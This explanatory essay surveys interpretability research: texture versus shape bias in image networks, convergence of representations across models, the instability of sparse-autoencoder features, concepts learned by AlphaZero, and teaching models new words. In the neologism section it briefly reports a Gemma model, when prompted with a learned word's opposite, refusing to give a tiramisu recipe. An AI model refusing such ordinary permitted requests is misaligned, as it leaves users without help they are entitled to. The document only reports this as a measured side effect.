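Networks recognise silhouettes and outline drawings much less well than people do, but they often fail on any unfamiliar kind of image, so this doesn't show that shape is the problem. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore set the two cues against each other in images that look more natural. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images with the shape of one category and the texture of a second. People and networks chose among 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match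 either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard CNN. Three other CNNs scored between 17% and 43%.

Geirhos and colleagues then altered every ImageNet image to match the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, so its architecture had not prevented it from using shape.

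### When small patches are enough

ImageNet itself may not require overall shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a variant of ResNet-50, called BagNet, that sees an image only as a collection of small patches. If $h_p$ is the representation of patch $p$ and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, the score for that class is

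$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot h_p .$$

Heylighen and Dewaele's formality score has the same form, but uses words instead of patches. The order of the pieces doesn't affect the result in either case.

BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of images when it used patches 33 pixels wide from images 224 pixels wide, and for 80.5% when the patches were 17 pixels wide. The figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 is about 93%. BagNet often recognised the tench by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

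This shows that local evidence is nearly enough to solve the task, but not that ordinary networks solve it the same way. To test this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images into textures that kept local detail but lost much of the overall shape. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older CNN, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked several separate regions of an image. When the regions were more than about 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the separate effects, as it would be in a BagNet. Deeper networks combined distant regions more.

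The patch strategy fails on Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues found that a BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 70% on ImageNet but only 10% when they trained and tested it on the stylized images, where ResNet-50 reached 79%. A network need not learn a global concept when local evidence is enough for the task, and the same design may learn more when that evidence is removed. Similarly, using recent words is easier for a language model than learning a global concept.

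Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also trace the bias mainly to training data. They trained CNNs on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and the CNNs learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. ImageNet models are usually trained on random crops, which make overall shape an unreliable cue because a crop may show only part of the object. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training together raised it to 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

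Researchers could also extract more shape information from the networks' later layers than the networks' answers reflected. The networks therefore encoded at least some shape information that they did not use.

### Local shape and overall shape

"Shape" in these experiments covers both the outline of a whole cat and the curve of its ear. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two using six silhouettes that VGG-19, a CNN, recognised. They made one version with each object's parts rearranged and another that kept the overall shape but had a sawtooth edge.

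VGG-19 still had the right label among its top five for five of the six rearranged objects, but for none of the sawtooth ones. People, by contrast, named 23% to 37% of the rearranged objects and 92% to 97% of the sawtooth ones, depending on how long they could look.

Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have no access to overall shape, but six silhouettes are limited evidence for so broad a claim. The jagged edges also added misleading local evidence, since VGG-19 often classified the silhouettes as curly-haired dogs. The researchers themselves warn of a "latency problem", in which a network has information about shape but other cues override it. Their results do show that local contours can outweigh overall shape in a network's answers, even without texture.

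### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the cue-conflict images favoured texture over shape. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and carried over colour and bits of contour too. Human participants also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

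They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut photographs into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid disrupted local shape as well. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while mostly preserving edges. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
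|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer, trained on class labels | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| Vision transformer, trained with captions (CLIP) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. They also found that networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas.

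The experiment is weaker evidence about overall shape. People certainly perceive overall shape, yet shuffling nine large pieces hardly affected them, presumably because one piece often contains a dog's whole face. A photograph contains enough redundant evidence that a viewer can still name the object when its parts are rearranged.

Comparing the columns is also risky, because a 6×6 shuffle may simply do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the damage on one scale. They described each image with a fixed set of handmade features and calculated $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

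$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

At equal damage, all five CNNs that Jiang and colleagues tested lost more accuracy when blurring removed texture than when a smooth warp distorted shape. This reverses the earlier conclusion, but Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. A warp keeps neighbouring parts together, unlike a shuffle. Burgert and colleagues had themselves measured more harm to contours from blur than from edge-preserving smoothing, so the blurred images probably lost some local shape too. What counts as equal damage also depends on the handmade features, so the dispute over texture and local shape remains open.

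### Preference and reliance

Cue-conflict tests measure which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes. Cue-suppression tests measure how much accuracy falls when one cue is suppressed and the others remain. The two tests can give opposite results for the same network.

Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class, and shape is worth 2 points and texture 3. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for "cat" and 3 for "elephant", so the network always answers "elephant" and has a shape bias of zero. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, either cue alone is enough to put "cat" first. Removing texture doesn't change the answer, so a suppression test would find no reliance on texture.

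Shape bias is also a ratio, so it can rise because a network has become worse at texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network whose answers match shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. They made separate images for shape and for texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct class among all its classes. Adversarial training, which makes networks resist tiny changes designed to fool them, had increased shape bias on the older images, but it did not improve the score for either shape or texture on the new ones.

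### The same pieces, two animals

Neither design tests whether a network can recognise an object when only the arrangement of its parts identifies it. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) devised such a test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to paint 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. At each step of generation, the program calculated one correction to make the picture look more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant, then combined the two.

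There are 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit only if it names both animals in a pair correctly, so guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that only averaged evidence from the 16 pieces would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero. BagNets, whose patches can cross the seams between pieces, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the seams evidently don't provide enough information to identify the animals.

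The best of the 86 networks tested were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They came close to human performance, but not all vision transformers did well. Two of similar size both had about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on class labels scored 23.6% on the anagrams, while SigLIP, trained on captions, scored 77.8%. DINOv2, trained without labels, scored 61.1%, and ResNet-50 scored only 16.7%. These networks also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

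Training on stylized images, which had greatly raised shape bias, barely changed the anagram score. Similarly, *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary one when the pieces of an image were out of place. A network can therefore prefer shape to texture and still depend little on overall shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that guidance from language moves networks towards shape on cue-conflict images, but for the same reason this is only weak evidence that they learn overall shape.

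Doshi and colleagues also intervened on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer's patches exchange information. At one layer of DINOv2 at a time, they let each patch attend only to patches within a distance of one or two, or only to patches further away. Blocking attention to distant patches in the middle layers sharply lowered the anagram score, while blocking attention to nearby ones made little difference. The transformer trained on class labels depended less on distant patches. This is causal evidence that DINOv2 uses long-range information to recognise the animals, although nearby patches could still interact at every other layer.

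In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another caption-trained transformer, the representations of two pictures were most alike when the pictures were made of the same pieces. By the last layers, the representations of two wolves made of different pieces were more alike than those of a wolf and an elephant made of the same ones. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more at every layer.

### Outlines filled with another scene

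In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) combined isolated shape with misleading content. They made cut-outs from the outlines and inner edges of photographed objects, then showed an unrelated scene through each cut-out.

When the shapes were plain black on grey, SigLIP2 named 65% correctly, DINOv2 55%, ResNet-50 32%, and a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images 21%. In the fogged mirror, SigLIP2 fell to 23% and the others to 6% or less. Most of the loss already appeared with fog and no scene behind it, so low contrast may explain more of it than the conflict between shape and content.

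People choosing among ten options correctly named 69.9% of a selection of the mirror images. On the same images and options, GPT-6 Luna scored 51.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.3%, so not all networks still fail to recognise such shapes.

Probes again detected more information than the networks' own answers reflected. DINOv2's classifier, limited to the 100 categories in the test, was right on 15% of the mirror images, while a probe trained on such images reached 36%. A second probe scored 25% with the correct cut-outs and about 1% with scrambled ones, so its accuracy did not come simply from the scene or the mirror. But a probe trained on the plain black shapes reached only 12% on the mirror images, so the network encoded shape differently for the two kinds of image.

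*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) had more success with transfer. Its probes learned to separate objects from their backgrounds, and for most of the transformers, the probes still worked well after random textures replaced the original ones.

### Where the comparison with text fails

In text, surface cues correspond to texture. A formal article that quotes "gotta" is a cue conflict, and putting a formal letter into lower case is a cue suppression. But formality has no real counterpart to the anagrams. Shuffling the sentences of a formal report would make it confusing but not casual, and it is hard to imagine a set of sentences that is formal in one order and informal in another. Overall shape is global because it depends on how the parts fit together, whereas formality is global mostly because the evidence for it is spread across the text. A method that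 ignores order can therefore capture formality much better than a BagNet can capture overall shape. It will fail mainly where arrangement does matter, as when a writer quotes someone else and the reader has to work out who said what.

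## Comparison between networks, and concepts without a human name

Researchers can also compare networks with one another, which requires no labels. If networks with different designs and training data learn the same representation, the world may favour certain categories, as the theory of natural latents suggests. People learn from the same world, so they may share those categories, and a concept that many networks encode would probably be a human concept. But networks may learn the same representation for reasons that have little to do with the world, and people may divide the world up differently.

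### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are like two kinds of shadow, and a network trained on either comes to represent the reality behind both.

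To compare an image network with a language model, they used captioned photographs from Wikipedia. The image network processed the photographs and the language model processed the captions. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in the two representation spaces. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

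Language models that predicted text better also matched image networks more closely. More detailed captions made the match closer still. In a separate comparison of 78 image networks, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while the weaker ones varied more.

Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations suit many tasks at once, that larger networks are better able to reach the best one, and that a bias towards simple solutions narrows the choice further. They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Their learner judges whether two observations occurred close together, and its best representation gives each pair a dot product of

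$$\ln \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

plus a constant. If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as chance predicts, this is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, whether the learner sees pictures or words.

The proof requires each observation to identify the event behind it, so that a photograph and a sentence about the same event carry the same information. Formality doesn't meet this condition, because a photograph of the closed library can't show whether the notice on the door is formal or casual. Agreement between image networks and language models is therefore almost irrelevant to formality, and the relevant evidence would have to come from comparing language models with each other.

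The highest agreement between an image network and a language model was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

### How size inflates similarity scores

To judge a score of 0.16, we need to know what unrelated networks would get. Suppose there are 1,000 items and each network lists ten neighbours for every item. An item has 999 possible neighbours, so each one on the first network's list has a 10/999 chance of also being on the second's. The expected score is

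$$\frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{10}{999} \approx 0.010,$$

however many numbers the networks use for each representation. A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times as high.

Other measures have a much higher baseline. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities of all pairs of items, so it reflects large-scale geometry. If two networks assign unrelated random vectors of $d$ numbers to $n$ items, the standard linear version of CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items, that is 0.43 for vectors of 768 numbers and 0.80 for vectors of 4,096. Real representations are less evenly spread, which lowers the baseline, but Gröger and colleagues show that longer vectors inflate the scores of real networks too.

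Depth also raises scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 32 layers give 1,024. Larger networks tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations are no more similar.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling. They pair each photograph with the caption of another, repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. They then take the score $\tau$ that unrelated pairings exceed at most 5% of the time and calculate

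$$\text{calibrated score} = \max\left(\frac{\text{score} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 only falls to 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after, and calibrated CKA did not increase systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. They conclude that more capable networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. A calibrated score has no natural scale, so they treat it as evidence that agreement exists, not as a measure of how much.

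### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is large-scale and depends on them. To test their objection to such comparisons, You et al. needed a large-scale measure that ignores exact distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ items with the least total length. Their score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

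After calibration, all 204 pairs of networks shared more links than expected by chance, and more capable networks generally shared more. The tree scores correlated with the neighbour scores at 0.968.

Next, You and colleagues gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the two networks. With lengths $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ on a common scale, the weight is

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\ln \ell_A - \ln \ell_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

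where $\tau$ now sets how much difference the measure tolerates. The last two columns of the table show how much of the original agreement remained.

| $\tau$ | Weight if one length is 10% greater | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because a stricter rule can only lower the weights. At both scales, agreement also rose less with capability as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, locally and globally, and much less on exact distances.

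The evidence for large-scale convergence is weaker than the evidence about distances, because a spanning tree contains a lot of local information. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Two items at most can share such a link, so these links make up at least half of the tree, and the tree score partly repeats the neighbour test. You et al. note that the tree captures only one form of large-scale structure.

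### Training an SAE twice

Comparisons can test the tools as well as the networks. If a network has a definite set of features and SAEs recover it, two SAEs trained on that network should contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the pairs' overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

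Two SAEs for Pythia-160m shared 42% of their 32,768 features, and two for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than top-k SAEs.

Some of the features that failed to recur had convincing labels. One label described definite articles and other words common in "formal and legal language", and it predicted the feature's activations with a score of 0.91 out of 1. The feature was matched, with a similarity of only 0.27, to one in the other SAE labeled as punctuation and short connecting words. The first feature seems to respond to surface cues, but someone searching for formality might have found it with one random start and missed it with another.

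Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing these unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features also tended to be more superficial, with automated labels that mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. This mildly suggests that a feature for formality would be stable, since formality isn't tied to particular strings.

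The unstable features weren't just noise, because those from different runs occupied much the same region of the representation space. SAEs can describe one region in several ways. Suppose the first SAE uses three perpendicular directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, and the second uses

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2u_1 + 2u_2 - u_3), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2u_1 - u_2 + 2u_3), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-u_1 + 2u_2 + 2u_3).$$

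The second SAE's features are also perpendicular and cover the same region, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any of the first SAE's three. With a threshold of 0.7, we would conclude that the two SAEs share no features. If formality varied within such a region, we would have to compare groups of features to find that the SAEs agreed.

Standard tests of SAE quality can miss these differences. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was slightly worse and probes on single features were about as accurate, but only 2% of the features closely matched those in the reference SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Two SAEs could therefore each have a different feature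 that scores well for formality.

### The same features on different neurons

Some comparisons instead miss features that two networks share. This can happen when the networks hold the same features in superposition but distribute them over their neurons differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) calculates how this affects scores that match individual neurons. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in the other responds equally to that feature and two unrelated ones, their correlation is only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, even though both networks may encode the feature perfectly well.

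Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. When the researchers compared SAE features instead of neurons, agreement between the paired networks rose clearly for those with 16 and 32 neurons. It fell for those with 8, probably because the two networks had kept different features. Agreement also rose in the deep layers of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and SAE features predicted human brain responses to photographs better than neurons did.

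The disagreement between SAEs for the same network limits what this method can show. If two SAEs for a single network share only 42% of their features, an overlap of 40% between two different networks would be close to the highest we could expect. Researchers who compare networks through SAEs should therefore also report the overlap between two SAEs for the same network. Neighbour scores and CKA are less affected by differences in how networks arrange features, because rotating a whole representation space doesn't change them.

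### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

A network may also have useful concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) still found directions in its network for many concepts that chess players already use. For a standard set of strategic themes, these directions ranked positions correctly in 92% of held-out comparisons. Strengthening the directions also helped the network solve puzzles on those themes, so the network used at least some of what they encode. This is fairly good evidence for inferring shared concepts from a shared world, because AlphaZero played by the same rules as people but wasn't taught by them.

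To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in a position with ones it had considered and rejected. They looked for a sparse direction along which positions in the preferred line scored consistently higher, or consistently lower if the plan was to prevent something. Many candidates applied only to one position or were already familiar, so they filtered them in two steps:

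1. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, and kept the concept if this version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both steps.

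Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so the percentages represent about 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and there was no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The result suggests that people can learn some of these concepts, but the study is too small to show how many.

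One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, because the weakness this created would later justify sacrificing the queen. The grandmaster first chose a more natural bishop move, but praised AlphaZero's after seeing the analysis. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards.

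The concept has no established name, but each part of the plan is familiar. Schut and colleagues also found links between the concept's direction and those for named concepts such as control of space. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. A search that starts from a list of named chess concepts could find the parts but miss the combination.

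### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should invent words for concepts without a human name, because familiar names encourage confirmation bias. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron in a language model whose activation tracked the sentiment of reviews fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would remind researchers that what the neuron tracks probably differs systematically from human sentiment. The same applies to an SAE feature labelled "formality".

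They also describe a way to teach a model a new word. They add the word to its vocabulary, put it in prompts such as "give me a ___ answer", and train only the word's vector until the model is more likely to give one set of replies than another. In one test, they had Gemma score its own replies and trained a word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Asking for replies that were "extremely" this word produced effusive text with an average score of 3.8 out of 5. Asking for the opposite produced replies averaging 3.2, including a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe.

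In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and short answers, on Gemma-3-4B-IT. On average, using the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal replies and the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant and put its description into the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, so the model could often explain a word it had learned only from examples. The method doesn't require a concept to have a human name, although all seven of these did.

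Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that made it answer in a single sentence. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had taught Gemini the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because both models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't normally use it that way. Both models come from Google and may share training data or methods, and a person might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave something out. Still, this is a small example of networks sharing a meaning that differs from the ordinary human one.

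### From agreement between networks to agreement with people

Image classifiers are a larger counterexample. The four CNNs that Geirhos and colleagues tested on cue-conflict images all chose texture more often than shape, while people nearly always chose shape. The networks shared this tendency because they had similar designs and the same training task. Adding more networks of that kind would have strengthened the agreement without bringing it closer to people's choices.

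Some of the similarity between networks comes from their design and inputs rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 paper on language models, reports that untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

Colour is a more favourable case. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and others from language models trained on text. All the maps roughly matched how similar colours look to people. But people wrote the text, and cameras are designed to record colour for human eyes, so human perception had already shaped both sources. More generally, language models learn from human writing, so it is hard to tell whether they share a category with people because it reflects the structure of the world or because people wrote about it.

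Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks could develop human-like representations because developers often aim for human-like systems, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (a 2025 review) derives a test from the hypothesis. If brains share the representation that networks converge on, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain recordings better. That trend would support the hypothesis, but it could also arise partly because developers prefer human-like systems.

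Even when networks and people agree, a similarity score can't identify the concept they share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that correlations between representations don't determine what the representations are about. Suppose 1,000 texts cover 100 topics, with five formal and five casual texts on each. Two networks represent topic strongly, and one of them also represents formality weakly. In both networks, the nine nearest neighbours of any text are the other nine on its topic, so with $k = 9$ the neighbour score is a perfect 1, even though one network doesn't represent formality at all.

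The score depends on the choice of texts as well as on the networks, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out about such comparisons in general. The difference would show if all the texts shared a topic, like the three library notices in the odd-one-out task. But to choose such texts, a researcher would already need to have formality in mind.
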